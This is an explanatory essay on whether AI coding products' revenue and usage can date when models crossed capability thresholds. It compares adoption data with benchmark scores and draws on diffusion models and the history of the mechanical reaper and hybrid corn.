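# AI Adoption and Revenue as Evidence of Capability Thresholds

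## The question and the facts needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release new models every few months. Observers usually judge each model by its scores on standard tests, but they can also look at its sales and usage. When a new model is good enough for work that earlier models did badly, people who need that work may start paying for the model, and startups may rebuild their products around it. A capability threshold is the point at which a model is good enough, at its price and speed, for a given user to gain by using it on a given task. The question is whether changes in revenue, usage and company strategy show that a model has crossed such a threshold, how precisely they date the crossing, and whether they do so more reliably than test scores.

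Most of the evidence comes from software development in 2024 and 2025, where the two measures moved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 real software problems, the models of the AI company Anthropic improved at a fairly even pace. The score went from 33.4% to 49.0% with an update in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). It reached 72.7% in May 2025 with the models that Anthropic's *Claude 4* introduced, and 80.9% that November, as Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* reported. Meanwhile some coding products went from almost no revenue to tens of millions of dollars a year within months. Segal (2025), in *Bolt*, put the product Bolt.new at $20 million in annualized revenue two months after its launch, and its competitor Lovable at $40 million after five. (Segal wrote for the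 research arm of Contrary, an investor in a rival company, Replit.)

A model's score can rise smoothly while its sales jump suddenly. A model that solves a few more problems each quarter may at some point become worth paying for, and customers could then arrive all at once. But sales also jump when a product is new, cheap, well designed or suddenly famous. A jump with one of these causes shows when the product became popular, but it is little evidence of what the underlying model can do.

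### Models, products and benchmarks

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to read and write, including computer code. Many companies that sell coding products rent a model instead of training their own. Their software sends text to the model developer's servers and gets text back, and the company pays by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) gave that model's price as $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million returned. The product is what a company builds around the model: the user interface, the standing instructions, the tools the model can use, and the payment plan.

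A model and a product built on it can arrive at quite different times. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but built it from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI had also trained the model further on conversations that people wrote and ranked, so ChatGPT added more than a new interface. Still, dating the underlying model from ChatGPT's user numbers would put it most of a year too late. Different products can also use the same model. Segal reports that Bolt.new and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf all ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in spring 2025. Any difference in their growth at that time must therefore come largely from something other than the model.

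A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers or outside testers score models. In one of Anthropic's internal coding tests, the model gets an open-source program and a plain-language description of a bug to fix or a function to add. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of these problems, against 38% for the older and more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Scores also depend partly on the test setup. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 72.7% to 80.2% when Anthropic let it make several attempts at each problem and used a second model to pick the best.

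Coding products differ mainly in how much of the work they hand to the model. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types, and the programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. GitHub Copilot, made by the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, began as autocomplete. GitHub (2021) described it as "suggesting whole lines or entire functions", and Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022) compared it to predictive text in email.

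A coding agent takes on a whole task, editing files, running the code and correcting itself over many steps, and the programmer looks at the outcome. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the company's agent, Claude Code, can search a codebase, write and run tests, and submit changes to a project's shared repository. Anthropic also reported that, in early testing, the agent finished some tasks in a single pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. This work is harder for the model than autocomplete because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

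App builders such as Bolt.new and Lovable turn a plain-language request into a working application. If a user asks for a customer database with logins, Bolt.new writes the program, connects the database and can put the result online. According to Segal, about two thirds of Bolt.new's users in March 2025 were not developers. Most of them presumably could not repair bad code by hand, so an error that a professional would fix quickly may end their project.

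A product can move from one of these kinds to another. Copilot started as autocomplete, and by May 2025 GitHub was planning to add a coding agent under the same name. A long revenue series for "Copilot" therefore covers both kinds of product.

Young companies usually report their growth as annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $2 million in one month has a run rate of $24 million, even if it earned nothing the month before. ARR, short for annual recurring revenue, strictly covers only the part that recurs, such as subscriptions, but people often use it loosely for the whole. Bolt.new's $20 million therefore means about $1.7 million in a single month, projected over a year. Run rates reflect changes quickly but are poor at showing whether new customers stay.

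### The releases and their dates

Seven releases come up again and again in the argument.

- GitHub Copilot opened as a free technical preview on June 29, 2021. It went on general sale on June 21, 2022, at $10 a month, as GitHub (2022) announced.
- ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, the date that the HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, give. Use was free.
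- GPT-4, the much more capable OpenAI model that followed, came out on March 14, 2023, as Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the same day.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on June 20, 2024. An update note in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) carries that date, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, wrote about the release that morning. Anthropic's launch post carries the date June 21.
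- The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed on October 22, 2024. Anthropic kept the name, the price and the speed, so "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" can mean either of two models with clearly different coding scores.
- Claude Code began as a limited research preview on February 24, 2025, the date on Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* product page. Anthropic opened it to everyone together with the Claude 4 models, whose launch Willison (2025), in *Live blog*, followed from the hall on May 22.
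- Claude Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025, as both Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* record. The model's technical name contains the string 20251101, which is easy to mistake for a release date.

The gap between preview and general release matters for Copilot and Claude Code because people can adopt a product well before they can freely buy it. More than 1.2 million developers had used Copilot by the time it went on sale. Some companies also get access to a model before the public does.

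None of these models is still among the most capable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on that index at release and was tied for 65th of 248 about a year later.

### The argument in four premises

The case for reading thresholds off adoption needs four things to be true.

1. People keep paying only for what works for them.
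2. When a model crosses a threshold, adoption soon shows it.
3. An analyst can separate a surge that a better model caused from a surge with other causes.
4. Benchmarks do the same job worse.

A renewal is stronger evidence than a first payment because the customer has already tried the product on their own work, while a first payment may come from curiosity. Payment is also a stricter test than use. Segal found that StackBlitz, the company behind Bolt.new, had over 3 million developers on its earlier products and an annualized revenue of less than $1 million. But customers can pay without benefiting. An employer may buy licences that nobody uses, or new subscribers may not yet have found out that the product disappoints them. The result is a false alarm, a rise in adoption that was not caused by crossing a new threshold.

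Adoption can also come late or never after a model crosses a capability threshold, because somebody has to build a product on the model and users have to hear of it. StackBlitz had early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and launched Bolt.new in October, so even a small company with its core technology already in place needed about four months before it could sell anything. The adoption lag is the time between when a model crosses a threshold and when this shows up in usage or revenue. If no visible rise ever follows, it is a missed threshold for anyone who watches only adoption.

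Separating causes is hard because companies change several things on the same day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on almost all of Anthropic's tests, but it also ran twice as fast and cost a fifth as much, as Willison noted, and it arrived with a new window in the chat product for viewing and editing code. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the price from Opus 4's $15 and $75 per million tokens to $5 and $25, and raised usage limits for many subscribers. One early customer quoted by Anthropic said that Opus models had always been the best but had been "cost prohibitive". The definition of a threshold includes price and speed, so a cheaper model can cross one without being more able. Users still benefit, but a forecaster would be wrong to read this as a jump in ability. The October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a cleaner case, since its SWE-bench score rose by almost 16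 points while price and speed stayed the same. But it came out in the same month as Bolt.new, and the effects of the two are hard to separate in monthly revenue figures.

Critics of benchmarks say they miss improvements that users notice at once. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, testers report that tasks "near-impossible" for the previous model a few weeks earlier had come within reach, though the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only 4.3 percentage points. Anthropic also describes a customer-service test in which a passenger has a ticket that cannot be changed under the airline's rules. The model found a legitimate way to change the flights by upgrading the cabin first, but the test counted this as a failure because its designers had not thought of it. Six months earlier, Willison had noted a remark made on stage at an Anthropic event that benchmarks "don't fully do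 justice" to Claude Opus 4.

Most of this comes from the seller, and the testers of Opus 4.5 were Anthropic's own staff. Techzine's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers as much reasoning as you want* provides some outside support, describing a long-standing gap between how good Claude models feel to use and where they rank. But the argument also requires revenue to reflect the improvement that the score missed. Benchmarks have a large timing advantage over revenue because a score is usually available on the day of release.

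Adoption can show when AI crossed a capability threshold if people pay for what works, they adopt it quickly, and an analyst can rule out other causes. The comparison with benchmarks is a stronger claim, and a forecaster who just wants a second source of evidence doesn't need it.

### Why forecasters want the date

Someone who knows when models crossed two thresholds can estimate how fast the field moved between them, and may project when models will cross the next one. Errors in the dates cause errors in both estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that models crossed one threshold in June 2024 and a second in November 2025, 17 months apart, and that the first took four months to show in revenue and the second took one. A forecaster who relies on revenue would date the crossings to October 2024 and December 2025, 14 months apart, and overestimate the pace by about a fifth. If a third threshold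 is as far beyond the second as the second is beyond the first, it would be projected for April 2027 from the true dates and February 2027 from the revenue dates. Had both lags been four months, the estimated pace would have been correct and only the projected date would have been late. A constant lag therefore does much less harm than a changing one, and there is reason to expect the lag to change, since the products and paying customers may already exist by the second crossing.

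Knowing when a threshold was crossed also links it to a level of ability. A forecaster may want to know the SWE-bench score of the first model good enough to support a commercial app builder, to guess what score some other kind of work would need. That score is about 33% if the June 2024 model crossed the threshold, or 49% if the October update was needed.

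## What it means to cross a capability threshold

Whether a score of 33% or 49% is good enough to sell depends on what a success is worth to the buyer and what a failure costs. A small decision rule makes this exact. Suppose a programmer hands a task to a model. With probability p the attempt succeeds and saves work worth V dollars. Otherwise it fails and costs the programmer L dollars, mostly in time lost finding and undoing the mistake. Every attempt also costs c dollars in fees and checking, however it turns out. The average gain per attempt is pV − (1 − p)L − c, which is above zero when

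p > (L + c) / (V + L)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If V is $60, L is $30 and c is $6, the threshold is 36/90, or 0.40. The programmer loses an average of $6.30 per attempt with a model that succeeds 33% of the time and gains an average of $8.10 with one that succeeds 49% of the time.

Those two success rates resemble the SWE-bench Verified scores of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a benchmark score is an average over tasks that somebody else picked, in one test setup, so it can differ from the user's own p. A programmer who hands over only small, well-described bugs might see 80% success from a model that scores 33%, while a colleague with a huge, badly documented codebase might see 10%. A programmer also may not want to keep a change that passes every automated test. Even an analyst who knew p would have to guess V and L, which differ between users.

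### How steady progress can produce a jump

Long tasks magnify small improvements in reliability. If a task takes 20 steps and the model has to get every step right, a model that is 95% reliable at each step finishes the task 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). A model that is 98% reliable finishes it 67% of the time. The programmer in the example loses a little under $4 per attempt with the first model and gains about $24 with the second.

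The same improvement doesn't change the decision for much shorter or much longer tasks. Both models are worth using for five-step tasks, where they succeed 77% and 90% of the time, and neither is worth using for 100-step tasks, where they succeed 0.6% and 13% of the time. A new model can therefore transform one kind of work without noticeably changing another.

This arithmetic treats steps as independent and every mistake as fatal, so it underestimates coding agents, which run their code and fix some of what breaks. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Better self-correction could therefore move a product past the threshold even if the model made mistakes just as often.

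The decision rule also adds a jump, because a rational user never uses the model below the threshold and uses it for every such task above it. But the gain just past the threshold is tiny. At a success rate of 41%, the programmer earns 90 cents per attempt on a task worth $60. Few people would change how they work for that, so some users will probably wait until the model is well past their threshold.

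The threshold also differs from user to user. The values below are invented to illustrate how large the differences can be among users of the same model.

| User and task | V | L | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer using autocomplete | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.01 | 0.18 |
| Programmer handing over a bug fix | $60 | $30 | $6 | 0.40 |
| The same fix where a mistake would reach customers | $60 | $300 | $6 | 0.85 |
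| Non-programmer who would otherwise hire a developer | $1,000 | $100 | $20 | 0.11 |

Autocomplete has a low threshold because a bad suggestion does almost no harm, which may be part of why it sold years before coding agents did. The threshold for non-programmers is even lower because their alternative is so expensive, but building a whole application is also much harder than fixing a bug, so p will be lower too.

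When users have different thresholds, adoption rises along a curve. Suppose that users' thresholds for some task follow a bell curve centred on a 60% success rate, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that all users see the same success rate. When that rate is 40%, about 2% of users gain from the model. The share rises to 16% at a success rate of 50%, 50% at 60%, 84% at 70% and 98% at 80%. The first ten-point improvement adds 14% of all users, while the second adds 34%. A surge in adoption can therefore come from an ordinary improvement within the range where most users' thresholds lie. The date of the surge then marks when the model became good enough for typical users, which is later than when it became good enough for the first users.

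### Capability thresholds and economic thresholds

A model can become worth using without becoming more capable. In the bug-fix example, if c is $16, the threshold is 0.51, and a user who sees 45% success doesn't adopt the model. If the developer then cuts its price so that c falls to $6, the threshold drops to 0.40 and the user adopts it, even though it solves the same tasks as before. This is an economic threshold, and it makes sense to reserve the term "capability threshold" for cases where the success rate itself rose past the level the user needed at a given price and speed.

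Price cuts cannot lower the threshold below L/(V + L), its value when fees and checking cost nothing. In the example, this is one third, so a model that succeeds 33% of the time is not worth using even if using and checking it cost nothing, because its failures cost slightly more than its successes save. Similarly, early tractors could not replace horses on corn farms at any price, according to Gross (2017), so replacing the horses required a better tractor.

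Releases that are both better and cheaper are harder to classify. Suppose that a new model raises p from 0.33 to 0.45 while c falls from $16 to $6. The user needs a p of 0.51 at the old price and 0.40 at the new one, so neither the better model nor the lower price would have led to adoption on its own, and no calculation can determine what share of the sale is due to capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 were both such releases, and the customer who had found earlier Opus models "cost prohibitive" was describing an economic threshold, at least in part.

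A better product around an unchanged model can lower the cost of failure, L, or raise the success rate, p. If an undo button and a live preview cut L from $30 to $10, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.23, and a model with 33% success crosses an economic threshold because it is now worth paying for. If the product instead raises p, for instance by feeding error messages back to the model so that it tries again, the product has crossed a capability threshold, but the underlying model has not improved. The model could already have reached the higher success rate at its release, provided that somebody could have built such a product with the methods known at the time. It seems best to date the model's crossing to its release and to count the months until the product appeared as adoption lag. This is debatable, because it is seldom clear what people could have built a year before they built it.

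A faster model usually has the same effect as a cheaper one. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour and a faster model saves ten minutes of waiting per attempt, c falls by $10, as in the price cut above. But when a late answer is useless, speed is part of capability. An autocomplete suggestion that arrives after the programmer has typed the line has failed, however good it is, so a faster model of equal quality succeeds more often.

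AI companies also use "capability threshold" in their safety frameworks to mean a level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Whether a model reaches that level is a separate question from whether customers benefit from using it.

### The mechanical reaper

Economic historians have argued over a very similar problem for sixty years. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated their reapers, horse-drawn machines for cutting grain, in the United States by 1833 and 1834, but farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. In 1966 the economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation for the delay. Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul A. David*, describe how he set aside ignorance, caution and other frictions and considered only whether a well-informed farmer would have gained from buying a reaper. A reaper was a large fixed cost, and on a small farm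 it could not pay for itself.

A farmer who harvests by hand pays for labour by the acre. A reaper costs the same whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, and it saves labour on every acre. If it costs F dollars a year and saves s dollars per acre, it saves money on any farm with more than F/s acres of grain. For example, a hypothetical machine that costs $23 a year and saves 50 cents an acre breaks even at 46 acres. If wages rise so that it saves 60 cents an acre, and its yearly cost drops to $21, it breaks even at 35.

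*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an unsigned and undated paper that takes David's figures from later articles, reports that he put the threshold for adopting a reaper at roughly 46 acres of wheat at the start of the 1850s. From 1849 to 1853 the average farm was 21 acres short of the threshold, which means it grew about 25 acres. Over the next four years it was only 5 acres short. Guinnane and Wright say the gap narrowed because farmers cleared more land, reapers became cheaper, and harvest wages rose during the Crimean War boom.

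The average farm was still too small even during the boom, so in David's account the buyers must have been farmers with more grain than average. Their number depends on how widely farm sizes varied. If acreages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 acres (again an invented figure), narrowing the gap between the threshold and the average farm from 21 acres to 5 would raise the share of farms above the threshold from 8% to 37%. David compared the threshold only with the average. In *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, Pomfret (1974) objected that this ruled out any quantitative test, and used the full distribution of farm sizes in Ontario instead. The resulting estimates followed the actual spread of the machine. Pomfret also found a critical region in which changes in wages or farm size that had previously made little difference suddenly had a large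 effect on the number of reapers.

The best-known objection to David is that farmers shared reapers. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, randomly sampled the McCormick company's sales ledgers and found that two or more people had bought the reaper together in 24% of cases in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Farmers' diaries and advertisements also described owners who cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. Two average farms of 25 acres each could together clear David's threshold, though neither could alone. Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, restates Olmstead's point that the relevant acreage is everything the machine will cut, whoever owns the land.

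How much the possibility of sharing machines weakens David's threshold model depends on how easily neighbours could cooperate. If sharing costs nothing, farm size doesn't matter, and if sharing is impossible, the threshold holds exactly. Pomfret found no evidence of shared reapers in Ontario and thought the layout of the farms there made the machines difficult to move around, but conceded that the case was far from proven. Guinnane and Wright judge that later research on the United States has tended not to support the simple threshold model. They add that farms with more land owned more machinery per acre in the 1860 census, so size probably mattered to some degree.

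A language model is much easier to share than a reaper, because someone who pays by the token can buy a single attempt even if they have only one task. Users still face fixed costs when they have to learn a tool or connect it to a company's systems. If that costs $200 a month, a programmer who gains $8.10 per attempt needs at least 25 suitable tasks a month to cover it, so heavy users will adopt first. A company like StackBlitz resembles a farmer who bought a reaper and also cut the neighbours' grain. It paid once to build Bolt.new around the model, and people with a single small project could then use it for the price of a subscription.

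Olmstead also doubted that anyone could place the threshold precisely. After correcting an error in the earlier calculation, Olmstead (1979) reported in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* that changing just two of David's inputs to fit the historical record nearly doubled the threshold. Nearly doubling the 46 acres would give almost 90. The notes to the 1975 article cite a working life of only five years for the machine and one manufacturer's credit terms that implied 29% interest. V and L are at least as uncertain for software. If a failed attempt costs the programmer $60 instead of $30, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.55, a shift almost as large as the gap between the SWE-bench Verified scores of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

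Farmers who would have gained from a reaper also needed the money to buy one. Olmstead's *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture* points out that farmers have typically bought machines in good years, when they had cash, and put off buying in bad ones. The regional sales in the Shenandoah paper fit this pattern fairly well. McCormick sold 105 machines in Pennsylvania, Virginia and Maryland in 1852 and 466 in 1854, when the Crimean War had made wheat expensive, but only 209 in 1858. High wheat prices may have given farmers more cash at the same time as high wages lowered the threshold, and the two effects can't be separated using annual sales.

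Whether the reaper itself improved is the dispute that bears most directly on AI. David assumed that it had not changed in any important way. On his account the boom of the 1850s reflected a purely economic threshold, because the machine had been good enough for twenty years and farmers bought it once wages, prices and farm sizes made it worthwhile. Olmstead argued that farmers bought later machines largely because they worked better than the heavy, unreliable prototypes of the 1830s. McCormick himself admitted that the first two reapers he sold, in 1840, were not very useful. If Olmstead is right, the boom followed a capability threshold, and the reaper became useful many years after its invention.

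Pomfret found that design improvements contributed most to the surge in reaper sales in Ontario, followed by the growth in farm size, then wages and prices. One design improvement was the self-raking reaper, which needed one operator instead of two. David had put wages and prices first for the American Midwest. The surge in sales is compatible with either ranking. To choose between them, Pomfret had to estimate how many reapers Ontario's farmers would have bought without each change, which required figures on farm sizes, wages and machine designs as well as the number of machines.

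## Why adoption comes late and what an adoption curve can date

When a product sells late, as the reaper did, it may have been poor until recently, or it may have been good for a while before buyers adopted it. For AI coding tools the delay is months instead of decades, but that is still long compared with the time between model releases.

### From a better model to reported revenue

After a model crosses a threshold, someone has to notice what it can now do. A company then builds a product around it, people hear about the product, some try it, and some of those pay. Outsiders see the revenue only when the company reports it, and a private company can choose when to do that.

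Some crossings skip most of these steps. If a company swaps a better model into a product people already pay for, those customers get the new ability the same day. This nearly eliminates the lag, but it may also eliminate the evidence, because customers on a flat subscription pay the same as before.

Building the product can take a long time. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the time between the development of consumer durables and their launch was long, and that products with a longer wait before launch also took longer to reach peak sales. If software behaves the same way, products that are slow to launch also tend to be slow to spread, and the total lag varies more between products than it would if the two delays were independent.

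Even professional developers can be slow to hear of a new tool. JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools and its own AI assistants, found that 90% of professional developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026. Only 57% had heard of Claude Code, eight months after its general release, and 18% used it at work, according to JetBrains figures cited in *AI Coding Agent Adoption in 2026* (Vaughan, 2026). So at least 33% of developers used some AI tool but had not heard of Claude Code.

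Individuals and large firms differ most in how they try and buy software. A developer can test a tool in an evening and pay for a month by card. Large firms take longer, as a survey of corporate software buyers by Levelpath, which sells software for managing purchases, shows. IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?* reports that, for AI software worth more than $10,000, 72% of purchases took at least 11 weeks from first need to final approval, compared with 57% for traditional software. The most common duration was 16 to 20 weeks for AI and 7 to 10 weeks for standard software, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Supply Chain Leaders Struggle to Keep up With AI Spend Control*. For AI purchases, 28% of buyers involved at least eleven people, and 58% of buyers named security reviews as a top cause of delay. Levelpath benefits if buying software looks slow, but a survey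 of 1,169 business decision-makers by the review site G2, covered by CFO Dive, also found that most companies set stricter requirements for AI products than for other technology.

The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer found a matching split in its 2026 survey of software engineers. At small startups, 75% of respondents used Claude Code, while at companies with over 10,000 employees, 56% used the older Copilot. COR Summit, which summarizes the survey, attributes this to purchasing cycles, existing contracts with GitHub and a preference for Microsoft's products. Some of those contracts may date from 2024, when the usual choice was a Copilot licence plus ChatGPT, according to *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (Orosz, 2026). A capability threshold will therefore probably show up later in revenue from large companies than in revenue from startups.

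Waiting can also be sensible. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, points out that a buyer chooses between adopting now and deciding later. Buyers can't recover the money they spend on training staff and reorganizing work, and Hall cites economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that a new computer information system costs about ten times as much as its hardware. A company that faces such costs and expects a better model in a few months may do well to wait even if the current model would already pay for itself, whereas an individual on a monthly plan risks only one month's fee.

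### Two explanations of the S-shaped curve

The share of people who use a new technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once few people are left to adopt it. A plot of that share over time looks like a stretched S. *Models of Technology Diffusion* (Geroski, 2000) reviewed the explanations for this shape and found "many ways to generate an S-curve". Two of these explanations dominate the field.

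In epidemic models, people hold back because they lack information, and they get it from those who have already adopted. The best-known version is the Bass model, from Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which ties the timing of a first purchase to the number of previous buyers. Let F be the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t. In the notation of Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, the model is

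dF/dt = (γ + λF)(1 − F)

Here 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted. They adopt at a rate γ because of outside influences such as news and advertising, and at a further rate λF because of people who already use the product. Marketing researchers call γ the coefficient of innovation and λ the coefficient of imitation, and usually write them p and q. When λ is much larger than γ, the curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because few users can spread the word, and it slows again at the end because few people are left to adopt. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well.

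Threshold models, also called probit models, don't require any contact between users. In these models, which include David's account of the reaper, each person adopts when the technology becomes good or cheap enough for them. For an AI product, the share of users who have adopted by time t can be written as F(t) = G(θ(t)), where θ(t) is the model's success rate at time t and G(θ(t)) is the share of users whose threshold is at or below θ(t).

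The two models of adoption can give identical curves. Suppose an AI product launches with a model that is already good enough for all its eventual users and never improves. These users hear of it at rates of γ = 0.02 and λ = 0.38 per month, so mostly by word of mouth. The second column of the table shows how many have adopted. The third column shows the success rates that would produce the same adoption if everyone instead heard of the product at once and adopted when the model passed their own threshold. These thresholds follow the earlier bell curve, centred on a 60% success rate.

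| Month | Share adopted | Success rate giving the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 47% |
| 6 | 33% | 56% |
| 9 | 64% | 64% |
| 12 | 86% | 71% |
| 15 | 95% | 77% |

The third column looks plausible, since it describes a model that improves by two or three points a month. In both versions, adoption reaches 50% between months seven and eight. If users were waiting for a better model, the model crossed the typical user's threshold at that point. But if they were waiting to hear of the product, it crossed the threshold at launch, and an analyst who uses the middle of the curve dates the crossing more than seven months too late.

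Young shows that the threshold model can fit any rising adoption curve in many ways, each pairing a different path of improvement with a different spread of thresholds. The model therefore makes no predictions until somebody measures either the path or the spread independently.

The shape of the curve still gives some information. Young proves that when adoption spreads by contagion alone, the percentage growth rate falls throughout, however much people differ in how readily they hear of things. In the example, the number of users more than triples between months three and six but less than doubles in the next three months. If a real product's percentage growth speeds up, steady word of mouth can't be the whole explanation. A better model could explain the change, but so could a price cut or an advertising campaign. Growth can also speed up without any outside change if people wait to see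 good results among earlier users, another mechanism Young analyses. In a later version of the paper, Young warns that comparing shapes is "not an identification strategy" and no substitute for data on individual adopters.

### Hybrid corn, where field trials gave a second date

Economists did have an independent measurement for hybrid corn. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing selected strains, and American farmers began adopting it in the 1930s. Because each locality needed its own hybrids, good seed reached different regions in different years. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted a separate S-curve to adoption in each state and crop-reporting district, and described each curve by its starting date, speed and ceiling.

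In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) dated the availability of good hybrid seed in each area to the year when hybrids reached 10% of its corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Griliches compared these dates with records, mostly from state yield tests, of when hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties in each area. The rank correlation was 0.93, so areas adopted hybrids in nearly the same order as hybrids became clearly better there.

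This is about the best historical support for inferring thresholds from adoption, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the dates. If every area had adopted hybrids exactly five years after they won its yield tests, the correlation would have been perfect even though adoption would have dated every threshold five years late.

Later points on the curve would have worked less well, because areas moved at different speeds. Some took about four years to go from 12% to 88% of their ceiling, while others took eight or more. Farmers doubted the new seed, and almost none planted their whole acreage with it the first time. They switched faster where hybrids added more bushels per acre and where farms grew more corn. Griliches notes that a large difference takes less time to discover than a small one. If programmers behave similarly, the lag will be shorter for a model that is far better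 than the alternative than for one that only just passes the threshold.

### Lags over two centuries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption dates from usage data for 15 technologies in 166 countries, and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The method infers the date from the bend in the usage curve on a logarithmic scale, regardless of the curve's height. Usage grows fastest just after adoption and then its growth rate levels off, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently.

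The curve often bent too little, or in the wrong direction, to date adoption. In the working version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) report that 394 of 1,278 estimates put adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention. Some of the data were noisy, some began long after adoption, and some showed growth speeding up. A coding product whose revenue grows by a constant percentage each month would present the same problem, because its revenue forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale and has no bend from which to estimate a date.

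Adoption lags have become much shorter. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and put the average lag at 51 years for the telegraph, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. But these lags start at invention, so they include any years before the technology was worth using. Fink and colleagues measure the electric car's lag from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get 37 years. For much of that time the cars were probably below most drivers' thresholds, so the lag between being worth using and being adopted, which is the one that matters for AI, was shorter.

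### Working back from a surge

Observed adoption is a series of threshold crossings that lags have spread out over time. Let C(s) be the number of users whose threshold the model crosses in month s, and w(k) the share of them who adopt k months later. The number of new users in month t is then

A(t) = C(t)w(0) + C(t − 1)w(1) + C(t − 2)w(2) + …

An analyst observes A and wants to infer C. Suppose one model crosses the thresholds of 600 users in June, another crosses those of 600 more in October, and each group adopts at an even rate from two to seven months later. The product gains 100 users a month from August to November, 200 a month in December and January, and 100 a month from February to May. The peak falls at the turn of the year only because the two groups overlap. Subtracting the average lag of four and a half months from the date of the peak gives August, but no model crossed a threshold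 that month.

The start of a rise is a better guide than its peak, because it depends only on the quickest adopters. Subtracting their two-month delay from August gives June, which is correct. But a rise doesn't always have a clear start. In Griliches's later work on fertilizer, use grew as a lagged response to a price that kept falling, so there was no single event to date.

Analysts don't know the lags precisely either. Suppose a coding product's revenue takes off at the end of December 2024, and the lag was between two and eight months. The crossing then happened between the end of April and the end of October. In those six months OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1-preview, and Anthropic released both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the product ran only on Claude, two candidates remain, and they differ widely in coding ability. Evidence that the lag was at least three months would rule out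 the October update, leaving only the original version. Even a little knowledge about how customers bought the product can therefore help identify the model.

Estimates of pace are more uncertain because they need two dates. If two crossings are actually 17 months apart, as in the earlier example, and revenue surges two to eight months after each, the surges could be anywhere from 11 to 23 months apart.

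### Growth rates and comparison groups

The level of revenue is a poor guide to recent events because it includes every earlier customer who still pays. If a product's revenue grows by 10% a month, it reaches a new high every month, even if no model has crossed a threshold for a year. A lasting rise in the growth rate, say to 20% a month, shows that something has changed.

In Vaughan's figures for January 2026, Copilot led with 29% of developers, but its use had levelled off. Claude Code had grown from roughly 3% to 18% in about nine months, an average of about 22% a month. Claude Code is therefore the better place to look for a new threshold. But two survey dates give only an average, so they can't show whether growth sped up after the release of Claude 4 in May 2025 or Opus 4.5 in November.

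A comparison group helps to separate a new model's effect on growth from causes that affect the whole market. Two coding products might both be growing by 8% a month when one switches to a new model and its growth rises to 20%. The other keeps its old model and rises to 14%. A shared cause, perhaps publicity about AI coding, presumably accounts for six points of the first product's increase, which leaves six for the new model. This estimate is too high if customers leave the second product for the first. If the second product would have reached 16% without those losses, the new model accounts for only four points.

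Griliches's corn areas allow this kind of comparison. Farmers in Alabama could have heard about hybrid corn long before 1948, but breeders had not yet produced a good hybrid for their area. An analyst might compare tasks in the same way for AI models. If use of a new model jumps for coding but not for writing, a price cut that applied to both is an unlikely explanation.

### Several thresholds behind one smooth curve

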